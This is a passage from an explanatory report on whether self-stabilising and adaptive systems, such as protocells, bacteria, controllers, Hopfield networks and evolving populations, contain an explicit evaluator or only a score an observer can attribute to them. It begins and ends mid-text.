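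where the three terms stand for the backward reaction, the forward reaction and decay. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose (kb = 0.45, kf = kd = 1), this becomes

dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A.

Decay is proportional to A, but production is proportional to A squared. A cell with very little A therefore loses it faster than it can make more. With a moderate amount production wins, and with a great deal the backward reaction takes over and brings A down again. To find where these balance, set the rate to zero. One solution is A = 0, a dead cell. The others are

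A = (0.5F ± √(0.25F² − 0.3)) / 0.15.

When the food level F is 1.4, the two nonzero equilibria are 7.57 and about 1.76. A cell that starts with more A than the lower value settles at 7.57, and in a cell that starts with less, A falls to zero. If F is below about 1.09, the expression under the root is negative and A = 0 is the only equilibrium, so every cell dies, however much A it starts with.

The threshold of 1.76 is an advance over Ashby's 45 degrees because it follows from the reaction rates, and would change with them, rather than being imposed. The modellers chose those rates, but chemistry would fix them in a real cell. The threshold also differs from the limits at which a cell bursts or vanishes. A cell just below it still has a working metabolism but can no longer sustain it on the food available.

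Barandiaran and Egbert divide the conditions in which the cell is alive into three regions. In the **viable region**, the cell will stay alive if the food supply stays the same. In the **precarious region**, it will die unless the food supply rises. In the **terminal region**, it will die however much the food supply rises, because there is a limit to how quickly food can get in, for example through the membrane.

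Degrees come from the precarious region. Take three cells in a place where F is 1. All of them will die if they stay there, so by the all-or-nothing standard nothing separates them. But suppose that something could carry them to a place where F is 1.4. The move will save a cell only if it still has more than 1.76 of A on arrival, and solving the equation shows how long each one has:

| A at the start | Time left for a rescue (in the model's units) |
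|---|---|
| 5 | 4.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 |

Barandiaran and Egbert express this urgency with the **normative field**. For each point in the precarious region, it gives the smallest steady increase in F that would bring the cell into the viable region before it is too late. The more depleted the cell is, the faster F must increase. Barandiaran explains why the definition uses a steady increase. A hungry animal doesn't have to eat everything at once, but if the norm required only that it eat before the point of no return, nobody could criticise it for waiting until the last instant.

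The field describes what would happen under conditions that do not yet hold. No molecule in the cell carries this information, and the two modellers say that norms of this kind have no causal effect. In this report's terms, the field is a built-in criterion for grading the cell's situation, which an observer with enough patience can calculate, though no part of the cell does the grading.

### Swimming up the slope

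A cell can still act in line with a field it does not contain. Barandiaran and Egbert count behaviour as norm-following if its effect correlates positively with the field, which here means it raises F when F needs to rise. They tested this with two simulations of **chemotaxis**, movement guided by chemicals, in which the concentration of food peaked at the centre and fell with distance.

In one simulation, the cell either ran straight ahead or tumbled, which set it off in a random new direction. It measured the change in food concentration over the last hundredth of a time unit, with a random error added. If the measured change was zero or positive, it ran. Otherwise it tumbled. The error was about as large as the real change over so short an interval, so the cell was often wrong. Cells that started reasonably close to the food still usually drifted toward it.

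The paper follows three typical cells that started at different distances from the peak. One began in the precarious region, moved toward the food, wandered away, then turned back and reached the viable region. It left that region once more before returning for good. A second cell was also alive at the end. The third moved slightly the wrong way at first, and its A had fallen to about 2 by the time it turned around. It then moved in the right direction but too slowly, and entered the terminal region. Three runs are too few to give a survival rate, but they show that failure in this model can be reversible and can vary in size, neither of which is possible with an all-or-nothing limit.

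The other simulation removed the randomness. The cell moved straight toward the peak, at a speed proportional to its distance x from it. With F = 2e^(−x²) and dx/dt = −0.1x, the food around the cell rises at the rate

dF/dt = 0.2 F ln(2/F).

This movement saves some cells that would die if they stood still. The equations give different outcomes for the three cells in the table. The one that starts with A at 5 dips to about 4.4 and recovers. The one that starts at 2.5 declines for more than three time units, to about 1.75, before it recovers. The one that starts at 2 dies on the way, even though it is moving in the right direction. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious region into an adaptive region, where behaviour can save the cell, and a futile region, where it cannot. The boundary depends on how fast the cell swims and how steeply the food rises, as well as on the cell's metabolism.

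The model has a gap, which its makers acknowledge. The simulated cell steers by F alone, so its metabolism has no effect on its movements, which would be the same whether it was starving or full. It follows its norms only because more food always happens to be good for it. As they put it, a system can follow a norm "blindly".

### What E. coli measures

The run-and-tumble simulation imitates *Escherichia coli*, a gut bacterium that swims by rotating several long filaments, each driven by a motor. When the motors all turn one way, the filaments form a bundle and the cell runs roughly straight for about a second. When some motors reverse, the bundle breaks up and the cell tumbles. A small signalling protein controls the reversals, and the cell tumbles more often when more of the protein is in its active form.

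Receptors in the membrane set the amount of active protein. When a sugar or amino acid binds to them, the amount falls and the cell runs for longer. One enzyme attaches small molecular tags, called methyl groups, to the receptors, and another removes them. Each extra tag makes a receptor more active, which offsets the effect of the bound food. Binding acts within a fraction of a second, but the tags take several seconds to adjust, so when the concentration of food rises, the amount of active protein drops at once and then recovers slowly. The number of tags serves as a memory of the recent concentration, and the amount of active protein depends on the difference between the remembered and current concentrations.

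This signalling protein is arguably an explicit evaluator. Receptors for several foods lower its activity, and receptors for some harmful substances raise it, so its level represents whether conditions are getting better or worse rather than the concentration of any one chemical. The motors respond to this level. A cell with a different receptor will follow a different chemical using the same motors, so the evaluation can change without a change in the machinery that acts on it. The signal is also graded, because the rate of tumbling varies with its level.

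This graded signal is unusual, though, because it tracks change and carries almost no information about the cell's condition. In any evenly mixed broth, thin or rich, the tags catch up and the signal settles at nearly the same level, so a starving bacterium and a well-fed one tumble about equally often. The signal is still enough for climbing a concentration gradient, which only requires comparing current conditions with those a moment ago. It also meets the first part of Di Paolo's definition more directly than a measurement of food would, because that part requires distinguishing between tendencies.

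But *E. coli* distinguishes tendencies in its surroundings, and these match its own prospects only as far as its receptors suit its needs. The bacterium swims toward some chemicals that it cannot use as food. Natural selection presumably tuned the receptors to chemicals that usually accompany food, and when such a chemical appears without food, the cell cannot correct the mistake.

### Steering by the metabolism

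The obvious improvement is to let the cell's behaviour depend on A as well as F. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo called this metabolism-based chemotaxis in 2010. Barandiaran and Egbert cite experiments showing that many species of bacteria steer by how chemicals affect their metabolism, including *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning. Such a bacterium would stop moving toward a chemical it could not use, and it could respond to a new food for which it had no receptor.

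Whether this amounts to an evaluator depends on how the cell does it. Suppose A acts on the motors directly. Its influence is graded, since A can take any value, and A is closely related to the cell's prospects. But A is the metabolism, so nobody could alter it without altering the cell's condition. It therefore fails the requirement that an evaluator could change while the other parts stay the same. The cell would respond to how well it was doing without having a separate part to represent that. This is the best candidate so far for the kind of adaptivity that Di Paolo thought might emerge from the whole. Many bacteria, however, have a receptor that responds to the cell's energy supply and passes a signal to the motors. A mutation can alter that receptor and leave the metabolism alone, so the receptor counts as an explicit evaluator.

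Steering by its own condition can mislead a cell, because A responds to food with a delay. The protocell that starts with A at 2.5 and swims straight for the food is doing the best it can, but its A still falls for more than three time units. A cell that ran when its A was rising and tumbled when its A was falling would tumble all that time and get nowhere. Food concentration would guide it correctly much sooner. Barandiaran and Egbert mention that behaviour could depend on some combination of A and food concentration, and by this reasoning a precarious cell would need one. It could also respond to whether the fall in A was slowing down, but that would take a memory like the methyl tags.

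### Forbidding and ranking

Barrett objects more generally that every value in this tradition derives from the continued existence of the individual. Such a value can only rule out states that lead to death, and does not distinguish between the states that remain. Barrett calls norms of this kind proscriptive, and doubts that they can account for growth, creativity or enjoyment. An adaptive system as Di Paolo defines it aims to restore its viability, never to become a new version of itself, so any improvement is luck. Barrett sums this up as proscriptive normativity "plus fortuitous change".

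The protocell supports the criticism. The normative field is zero throughout the viable region, because nothing there needs to change. A cell at F = 1.1 and a cell at F = 2 will both live indefinitely, so the field does not rank one above the other. The same problem arises at the cliff edge. The woman there will stay alive as long as nothing changes, so she is in the viable region, where the field gives her no reason to step back. Barandiaran and Egbert have introduced degrees only for systems that will die unless something changes.

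The simulated cell keeps climbing toward food once it is safe, but only because its steering responds to food regardless of need. So the model reproduces the behavior of a bacterium that seeks more sugar than it needs, but doesn't explain why the bacterium does this.

If we allow for accidents, we can use the equations to rank viable states by how large a loss each can survive. At F = 1.1 the cell settles with A at 4.0 and its threshold is 3.33, so suddenly losing a fifth of its substance would kill it. At F = 2 it settles at about 12.2 with a threshold of 1.09, and it could lose nine tenths and recover. Both cells are equally alive, but the first is in more danger because it is closer to the cliff edge. Survival in a world where accidents happen is therefore enough to give a positive preference for some viable states over others. Ashby's argument about settings that survive repeated knocks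 also relied on this difference in how much disturbance a state can withstand.

Barandiaran also suggests removing the neutral zone. Suppose the cell bursts if A rises too high, and the bursting point is below the level at which A would settle. Then no amount of food is safe to leave alone, so the cell must keep switching between eating more and eating less, and the field is never zero for long. Barandiaran thinks real organisms are more like this, because no known form of life stays viable without constant regulation.

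Neither reply resolves Barrett's doubt. In Barandiaran's version, the norm still specifies only the least an organism must do to avoid disintegration. A margin of safety ranks more states, but only by how they affect survival, and widening it stops mattering once it covers every likely accident. It gives people no reason to get better at chess, for example, because they can survive however badly they play. An organism might also improve by widening its viable region, as animals do when they gradually develop tolerance to a poison. Barandiaran and Egbert mention this possibility, but their cell can't do it because its metabolism is fixed.

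### Does regulation need a part of its own?

Biologists who otherwise share this approach still disagree over dedicated mechanisms. Bich, Mossio and colleagues (2015) argue in *Biological regulation* that an organism regulates itself only if it has a distinct subsystem for the purpose. They distinguish regulation from dynamic stability, in which a cell's whole network of processes counteracts a disturbance because of how the processes are connected, as the protocell's reactions do when A strays a little from 7.57. Regulation is second-order control, in which a subsystem responds to the disturbance by changing how the basic processes of production and maintenance run. The subsystem's activity is decoupled from those processes, meaning that the flow of material through them does not dictate it.

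Their examples include bacterial chemotaxis and the lac operon, a group of genes in *E. coli* for digesting milk sugar. A protein sits on the DNA and blocks these genes until milk sugar is present. The protein affects whether the digestive enzymes get made but takes no part in digestion itself.

Decoupling resembles the condition that an evaluator could change while the other parts stay the same. If Bich and colleagues are right, any organism that regulates itself already has most of what an explicit evaluator requires. But their account does not require the subsystem's state to represent how well the organism is doing. The protein on the DNA registers milk sugar, which is a fact about the food supply, and responding to it is beneficial because of how the cell is built.

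Cristian Saborido, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio offer a related account that uses this architecture to explain better and worse. They argue that basic functions are all or nothing, and that a part can malfunction only when a regulator signals it to do something and it fails. Their example is a coronary artery that works well enough at rest but cannot widen when the nervous system prepares the body to run. Barandiaran replies that this leaves out obvious malfunctions. An artery so stiff that it restricts the blood even at rest would not count as malfunctioning, and neither would a nervous system that failed to react to danger, unless some higher regulator had signalled it to react. Much regulation is also continuous. The heart speeds up and slows down all day without switching between two modes. It can also be hard to tell the regulator from what it regulates, because the substances that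 enzymes act on often control the enzymes.

Barandiaran's normative field allows for degrees of better and worse without a second order of organisation. If a body is too cold, a process that warms it fast enough is functioning. He calls a process that warms it too slowly subfunctional, and one that cools it further malfunctioning. These distinctions depend only on the required rate of change and the actual one. Barandiaran adds that someone can accept two orders of organisation and still hold that all the norms come from the organism as a whole.

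Barandiaran has the better case on where the standard comes from, since the protocell has graded norms and no regulator. But the evidence so far favours the other side on what it takes to act on that standard. The protocell made no progress until its makers gave it a way to compare food concentrations, and *E. coli* uses receptors, enzymes and a signalling protein for the same job. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, goes further and grounds the purposiveness of organisms in their ability to control their own internal dynamics and behaviour, because self-production alone is too narrow a basis. A cell whose metabolism drove its motors directly would be the counterexample, and how well it did would depend on whether its metabolism responded to food quickly enough to guide its movement.

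## Does every self-stabilising system contain a hidden score?

A marble rolling round a bowl loses energy to friction until it stops. An observer could rank its states by energy, with rest at the bottom as the best, and describe the marble as minimising its energy. If every stable system can be described this way, then the homeostat and Watt's governor also have a score, and whether a system has an evaluator seems to depend on how we describe it.

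The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov generalised the marble's energy in 1892. A **Lyapunov function**, usually written V, assigns a number to every state of a system. The number is zero at the resting point and positive around it, and it falls along every path the system can take. On a map of the states, the contours of V near the resting point form closed rings, and every path crosses them inward. The strength of the method, as Kellett (2015) explains in *Classical Converse Theorems in Lyapunov's Second Method*, is that it establishes stability without solving the equations of motion. For the system dx/dt = −x, for instance, V = x² will do, because

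dV/dt = 2x (dx/dt) = −2x²

which is negative unless x is already zero. The marble's energy is a slightly weaker case, since it stops falling for an instant whenever the marble turns round on the slope.

### From stability back to a score

Lyapunov started from a function and concluded that the system was stable. Converse theorems start from stability and conclude that a function exists. Lyapunov proved one for linear systems, and in 1949 José Luis Massera proved one for any system that returns to its resting point after small disturbances, provided that its equations stay the same over time or repeat periodically. Massera's function is

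V(x) = ∫₀^∞ α(|φ(τ, x)|) dτ

where φ(τ, x) is the state that the system will reach a time τ after starting from x, the bars measure its distance from the resting point, and α is a scaling function chosen to keep the total finite. V adds up all the distance that still lies ahead. As time passes, less of it lies ahead, so V falls. For dx/dt = −x, with α squaring the distance, the integral comes to x²/2. During the 1950s Massera and Jaroslav Kurzweil extended the result, so that smooth Lyapunov functions exist for a very wide class of stable systems. The exceptions include some systems that stay near their resting point without approaching it, which may have no Lyapunov function that depends on the state alone.

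In this thin sense, every self-stabilising system does contain a hidden score. But to evaluate Massera's formula, one must already know the system's entire future. Kellett points out that finding an explicit V for a nonlinear system is hard even when a theorem guarantees that one exists. Engineers may spend years looking for the function that the system supposedly minimises.

A stable system also has many Lyapunov functions, and they rank states differently. Suppose that x and y both decay to zero independently. Then x² + y² and x² + 100y² both fall along every path. The state (0, ½) is better than (1, 0) under the first formula (¼ against 1) but much worse under the second (25 against 1). Nothing in the motion favours either formula. Likewise, every setting that brings the homeostat's four magnets back to the centre has infinitely many Lyapunov functions, and the relays respond to none of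 them.

### Cycles and separate hollows

Many systems never come to rest. A heart beats, and predator and prey populations may rise and fall for ever. Charles Conley's 1978 fundamental theorem of dynamical systems covers these cases too. *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions* (Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman, 2026) surveys the theorem and later work based on it.

Conley called a state chain recurrent if the system can return to it with occasional nudges, no matter how small the nudges must be or how long the system must run between them. Every state on a cycle is chain recurrent because the system returns to it without any nudges. Conley proved that any continuous flow on a closed and bounded space has a function that stays constant within each connected group of chain recurrent states and falls along every other path. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022) applies the theorem to games and describes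 each state as either chain recurrent or on a downhill path between chain recurrent groups.

After a jolt, a pendulum clock settles back into its regular swing, and Conley's function falls as the clock settles. Within the regular swing, the function is constant. Any function that never rises along a path must be constant if the path returns to its starting point, because a fall would require a later rise. So no score of this kind can rank one moment of a regular heartbeat above another, or a year with many rabbits above a year with few in a repeating population cycle.

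Not all recurrent motion is like this. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a point that moves clockwise round a circle until it reaches an arc where everything stands still. Tiny nudges can carry the point across the arc, and it then continues round the circle, so every state is chain recurrent and Conley's function is constant everywhere. Yet a different function does decrease along the moving part. Later mathematicians handled such cases by limiting the sum of the nudges as well as the size of each one. Under this stricter definition, the states in a true cycle are still unranked.

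A more serious gap for a theory of improvement is that the hidden score ranks separate attractors arbitrarily, when a self-improving system most needs to compare one stable arrangement with another. In an egg box, no path leads from one hollow to another, so the motion gives no basis for ranking them. Conley's construction assigns a function to each attractor, divides the first function by 3, the second by 9, the third by 27 and so on, and adds them up. Which of two hollows gets the lower total therefore depends on the order in which the mathematician lists the attractors. Ashby's argument about sturdy settings did rank stable arrangements, but it relied on how often outside disturbances dislodge them, which the undisturbed motion doesn't include.

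### A controller that turns itself up

A simple self-adaptive controller shows how far a Lyapunov function can be from anything the machine measures. Take a chemical tank whose reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it warms. Let x be the tank's temperature above the desired level. Without cooling, the excess grows at the rate ax, where a depends on the chemicals and nobody has measured it. A controller cools the tank in proportion to the excess, with a strength k that it adjusts itself:

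dx/dt = (a − k)x

dk/dt = g x²

The excess shrinks once k is larger than a. The controller raises k as long as any excess remains, and raises it faster when the excess is large. The constant g scales the rate of increase. *Funnel control* (Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan, 2023) uses this system to introduce a kind of adaptive control, dating from the 1980s, that does not estimate the unknown a.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves g x dx = (a − k) dk. With a = g = 1, and with x = 1 and k = 0 at the start, integrating gives

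(k − 1)² + x² = 2

so the path is part of a circle of radius √2. The excess rises to about 1.41, where k reaches 1, and then falls towards zero as k approaches 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The controller ends up with more than twice the strength that it needed.

To prove that this works for every a, choose any fixed number k* greater than a and let

V = x²/2 + (k − k*)²/(2g).

Its rate of change is

dV/dt = (a − k)x² + (k − k*)x² = −(k* − a)x²

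which is negative whenever x is not zero. Hence V falls throughout, k cannot grow without limit, and x must die away. The values below are for k* = 2.

| Time | x | k | x² | V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 0.62 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 2.36 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Much later | 0 | 2.41 | 0 | 0.09 |

The controller cannot compute V because k* must exceed a, and the controller has no access to a. An engineer with a safe upper bound on a could compute V, but could also fix k above that bound and leave out the adaptation. V also does not define a target. It is lowest at k = 2 if k* = 2, and at k = 10 if k* = 10. Both versions of V fall along the whole path, but k in the tank stops at neither value.

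The controller reads x². In a real machine, some component would measure the excess and square it, and the part that raises k would respond to the result. This is an explicit, graded evaluator, though a crude one. During the first 0.62 units of time, x² doubles while V falls from 2.5 to 1.5, so the measured signal gets worse while the adaptation is succeeding. The excess is the same at times 0 and 1.25, although it is growing at the first and shrinking at the second. A controller that judged each change in k by whether x² had just gone down would have undone the early changes. This one works because it only adds up x², without comparing readings, and because more cooling is always the right response.

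The controller also contains a quantity that moves in only one direction, namely k. An observer might take −k for a score that falls, but k is a running total of past trouble, and it can go on rising when no adaptation is needed. Suppose that sunlight adds heat at a constant rate d, so that dx/dt = (a − k)x + d. If k levelled off, x would have to approach zero, because any lasting excess raises k. But with x near zero the sunlight would warm the tank again. So k grows without limit. Once k is large, cooling and sunlight almost balance, x is close to d/(k − a), and

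k − a ≈ (3g d² t)^(1/3).

With g = d = 1, k exceeds a by about 14 after a thousand units of time and by about 31 after ten thousand. Berger and colleagues find the same growth in a similar case where the disturbance gradually levels off. The excess keeps shrinking, so judged by temperature alone, the controller improves for ever. In practice it becomes useless, because with an enormous k the slightest thermometer error would cause violent changes in cooling. The earlier V doesn't reveal this problem, because it works as a score only when there is no sunlight. Sunlight adds a term dx to dV/dt, so V rises whenever the excess is small and positive.

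Engineers repair the controller by adding a dead zone. They choose a tolerance λ and let k rise only while the excess is larger than λ, so adaptation stops, as it does with Ashby's relay, when the result is acceptable. Then k settles at a finite value, but the temperature is only guaranteed to approach the band within λ of the desired level.

*Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) uses a function of the same form as V to examine a controller with an "identifier", a part that estimates the unknown quantity. Without disturbances, the controller works well, but its estimate need not converge to the true value.

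### Hopfield's energy

The physicist John Hopfield made hidden scores famous in the study of neural networks. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), he described a memory that can retrieve a complete item from a fragment, as when part of a bibliographic reference brings back the whole. Each artificial neuron is either on (s = 1) or off (s = 0). At random moments it adds up the signals from the others, weighted by the strength Tᵢⱼ of each connection, and switches on if the sum is above a threshold and off if it is below. With the threshold at zero, and with equal strengths in both directions between any two neurons, Hopfield defined the network's energy as

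E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where the sum runs over all pairs of different neurons. When neuron i changes by Δsᵢ, the energy changes by

ΔE = −Δsᵢ Σ Tᵢⱼ sⱼ.

A neuron that is off switches on if it receives a total of +2, and one that is on switches off if it receives −2. In both cases, E falls by 2. Since the network has finitely many states, it must eventually stop.

No neuron has access to the network's energy, E. Each has only its own input, which equals the amount by which E would fall if that neuron were on instead of off. The network thus contains the slope of E, one component per neuron, but not E itself. This is why a purely local rule can bring the whole network to rest at a low point of E.

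To store memories, Hopfield set the connections so that the desired patterns would be low points of E, but the match was imperfect. In simulations with 30 neurons and five memories, about 85 per cent of random starts ended in one of the intended patterns or its mirror image, with every neuron reversed. Another 10 per cent ended in meaningless stable states, and the rest ended close to a memory. Errors became severe beyond about 0.15 memories per neuron. A network that settles into a meaningless state has still minimised its energy, so falling energy does not guarantee correct recall.

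The energy also depends on the symmetry of the connections. Suppose neuron A copies neuron B while B does the opposite of A. They will switch on and off in turn forever, and by the argument about cycles, no function can rank their states. When Hopfield gave 30-neuron networks random, asymmetric connections, most runs still ended in a stable state, but some fell into simple cycles and others wandered chaotically within a small region. The neurons followed the same rule in all of these networks, so an observer would have to check the connections to tell whether E was a Lyapunov function.

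### Optimisation without an optimiser

In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint proposed defining an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations towards a small target set, and continues to do so despite disturbances. The definition does not require a score. A ball in a valley qualifies, and so does a building site with its workers, who will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite does not qualify, because a push leaves it in a new orbit.

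Flint's definition resembles this report's definition of improvement-directed, except that Flint counts a configuration as either in the target set or outside it, so a system that has reached the set cannot improve further. The definition helps identify systems that resist interference, which was part of its purpose, but it does not distinguish the ball from the builders. Flint adds other measures for that. One is duality, the extent to which we can separate the thing doing the optimising from the thing it works on. Another is retargetability, whether a tiny change would make the system pursue a different target just as reliably. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no tiny change will make the ball roll to a different part of the valley. A tree is somewhere in between, because growing leaves of another shape would require the same genetic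 change in all its cells.

Flint's first example, a short program that finds the square root of two, illustrates a further distinction that the essay does not draw, between computing a score and using it. The program starts from an estimate x of 1 and repeats a few steps. It computes an objective, (x² − 2)², which is zero when the estimate is right. It then computes the slope of that objective, 4x(x² − 2), and moves x a small distance downhill. If someone overwrites the estimate while the program is running, it recovers, at least from any modest positive number (an estimate of −1 would lead to minus the square root of two). The program uses only the slope to update x, so it would behave identically if a programmer deleted the line that computes the objective.

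### Surprise as a score

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's **free energy principle** extends the language of hidden scores to anything that keeps its form over time. Its basic quantity is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a state's probability, which is low for states the system often occupies. A marble in a randomly shaken bowl spends most of its time at the bottom, where surprisal is lowest, and on average it drifts towards lower surprisal. *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024) accordingly treats surprisal as a Lyapunov function for the system's dynamics.

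The principle also needs a boundary between a system's inside and its surroundings. This boundary is called a Markov blanket, and it is a set of states, such as those of the sense organs and muscles. Given the state of the blanket, the inside carries no further information about the outside. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) states the central claim as a conditional: if a system has a Markov blanket and we can describe it as if it had a model of what causes its sensory states, then we can rewrite its equations as descent on variational free energy, an upper bound on surprisal. The rewritten equations also contain a divergence-free component, a circulating flow that plays much the same role as the cycles in Conley's theorem.

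*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026) summarises two objections, one to the boundary and one to its interpretation. The first is that an analysis of weakly coupled linear systems found that blankets require unusually sparse connections, whereas Friston expected them wherever forces act only at short range. The second is that an observer who draws a blanket after the fact can redescribe any dynamics as inference (the "Markov blanket trick"), which makes the claims hard to falsify. Flames and organisms are difficult cases because they exchange matter with their surroundings and their boundaries move. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) argues that earlier work relied too heavily on static blankets, and allows the blanket to move.

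The dynamics have prompted a similar exchange. In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2021), Aguilera, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley argue that the usual formulation of the principle is uninformative about many physical systems. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022), Sakthivadivel accepts that their derivations are largely correct at the points he examines, but thinks that a version based on whole paths instead of momentary states would restore the principle's explanatory power.

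Even if the defenders win these arguments, surprisal is a poor standard for improvement, because an observer derives it from the system's habits. If a house's faulty heating always holds it at 12 degrees, the house has low surprisal at 12 degrees, and a repair that brought it to 20 would at first produce high surprisal. The defenders mostly write that systems behave "as if" they minimise free energy. *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) warns that dropping those words would confuse a description of the system with the system itself. A program written to calculate free energy and act on the result may well contain an evaluator, but the evidence for that is in its code, and the general principle adds none.

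### Must a good regulator contain a model?

Ashby made an influential argument about what a successful system must contain, though it concerned models rather than scores. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) considers a regulator whose action, together with the system's state, determines an outcome. The best regulator makes the outcome vary as little as possible, as measured by its entropy. Suppose that in one state of the system the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. It could make the outcomes less varied by more often taking the action that leads to whichever of the two is already more common overall, so it isn't optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator might take in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always take the same one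 without doing worse. The simplest optimal regulator's action is thus a function of the system's state, and Conant and Ashby called such a function a model.

"Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" (Conant and Ashby, 1970) proves much less than its title promises. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that other regulators could be equally successful without being models, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth objects that their proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system, and that a device that merely copied the system's state would count as a model. He argues that they proved the regulator is equivalent to one that works out the system's state and then acts on it, not that it actually works out the state. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, makes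 a similar complaint and requires a model to produce predictions that the agent can use. The theorem also measures good regulation by the low entropy of the outcome, which means how constant it is, so a house that is always at 12 degrees would count as perfectly regulated even if that is too cold.

Wentworth also found conditions under which something inside the regulator must match the world. The regulator receives information in two stages, and the second determines which of many problems it has to solve. It must store what it needs from the first stage in as little memory as possible. If the problems are varied enough, an optimal regulator's memory must correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given what it has observed. This follows from having to prepare for unknown tasks with minimal memory, and success at one fixed task would not require it. The theorem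 shows that the regulator needs a record of facts, but not that it needs a part that rates how well things are going.

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can interpret a good regulator as having beliefs about its environment. They drop the claim about what the regulator contains. The observer first chooses a good set, the combinations of agent and environment states that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if some nonempty part of the good set is closed, meaning that the combined system never leaves it once inside. The observer can then treat each state of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that can accompany it within the closed set. These beliefs always update consistently because the system never leaves that set.

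A thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 23 degrees. If the room can be anywhere from 19 to 22 while the contact is closed, and from 20 to 23 while it is open, those ranges are the thermostat's two beliefs. The theorem applies to every good regulator, including a doorstop, which has only one state and so permanently "believes" that the world is in the closed set. Virgo and colleagues accept this result and call the doorstop's model trivial, unlike that of a detective whose beliefs change with every clue. They also acknowledge that the good set comes from the observer, and that another observer could choose a different one for the same machine. Their theorem therefore cannot show that the regulator contains a standard, because the observer has to supply one before the theorem applies.

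### Changing the score and nothing else

A stable system behaves as if it were minimising many different functions, or maximising their negatives, whether or not any part of it computes one. Acting as if it maximised V is therefore almost no evidence that a system contains V, however well V fits, because we would observe the same behaviour either way. A better test is whether an evaluator could change while the other parts stay as they are.

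| Supposed score | Attempt to change it alone | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| V in the proof about the tank | Choose a different k* | None on the tank |
| The tank controller's measurement of x² | Add a dead zone | The controller tolerates a larger excess |
| Energy of Hopfield's network | Impossible without changing the connections that drive the neurons | No separate part to test |
| Objective in the square-root program | Replace the 2 with a 3 | None: the program still finds √2 |
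| Slope in the square-root program | Replace the 2 with a 3 | The program finds √3 |

Only the measurement of x² and the slope pass. The objective fails because nothing reads it, even though the program computes it at every step. So we have to show both that a quantity inside the machine tracks V and that changing the quantity changes what the machine does.

Flint's retargetability test is similar to this one but easier to pass. Watt's governor, for example, can be retargeted through its linkage, although it has no evaluator. Retargeting a system shows that something fixes its standard, but not whether that something is a report that other parts read or just the shape of the machinery.

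V affected the tank through the choice of adaptation rule. When k rises in proportion to x², the terms containing k cancel in dV/dt, and the proof holds for any value of a. Engineers often choose adaptation rules for this reason. They use V to decide how the controller will change itself, but the controller they build doesn't need V to run.

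## Does the evaluating only move to evolution, the designer or training?

The tank controller works because an engineer chose its adaptation rule using a Lyapunov function. Ashby chose the angle at which the homeostat's relays close, and natural selection presumably tuned the receptors of *E. coli*. In each case a slower process, or **outer loop**, set the rules by which the system adapts. This suggests an objection, the **relocation argument**, to the idea that a system can adapt well without an evaluator. The objection is that such a system does well only because something else has already separated good rules from bad ones, so removing the evaluator from the system just moves it to evolution, the designer or training.

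If someone rewired the homeostat's relays to close when the magnets were near the centre, the machine would discard every good setting and keep the bad ones. Something does have to explain why the relays are the right way round. But the argument that the evaluating only moves elsewhere also depends on the assumption that whatever explains this must itself evaluate. Natural selection is the best test of that assumption, because no earlier process chose its rules.

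### Ninety-six generations

Suppose that 1 per cent of a large population carries a variant that leaves 1.1 offspring for every one that the ordinary type leaves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, sets out the standard equation for how selection changes a type's share x of the population in one generation:

new x = x f / ⟨f⟩

where f is the type's fitness, meaning its rate of reproduction, and ⟨f⟩ is the average fitness of the population. Dividing the variant's equation by the ordinary type's cancels the average, so the ratio between the two types grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation. For the variant to reach 99 per cent, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, which takes

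ln 9,801 / ln 1.1 ≈ 96 generations.

Average fitness rises from 1.001 to 1.099 along the way, although nothing in the population computes it. It appears in the equation only because the shares must add up to one. An animal's own fitness isn't a report either. Its offspring are the spread of its type, so nobody could alter their number and leave the spread alone. Fitness is therefore a built-in criterion of natural selection, and the population is improvement-directed by that criterion even if none of its members ever changes. (In a small population, chance may eliminate the variant while it is still rare.)

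In 1930 the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the simplified version that Harris derives, without mutation and with a fixed fitness for each type, average fitness changes in one generation by

Var(f) / ⟨f⟩

where Var(f) is the variance of fitness in the population. When the two types are equally common, the variance is 0.0025 and the average is 1.05, so the average gains about 0.0024. A variance can't be negative, which makes the theorem look like a law of progress.

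### When selection makes everyone worse off

The progress depends on each type's fitness staying the same as the population changes. In a prisoner's dilemma, each type's fitness changes with the population. Each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate.

Imagine animals that each meet one random partner per generation. A cooperator gives up 0.1 offspring to provide its partner with 0.3, and a defector gives nothing. If everyone starts from 1 and a share p of the population cooperates, the average fitness of each type is

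cooperators: 0.9 + 0.3p

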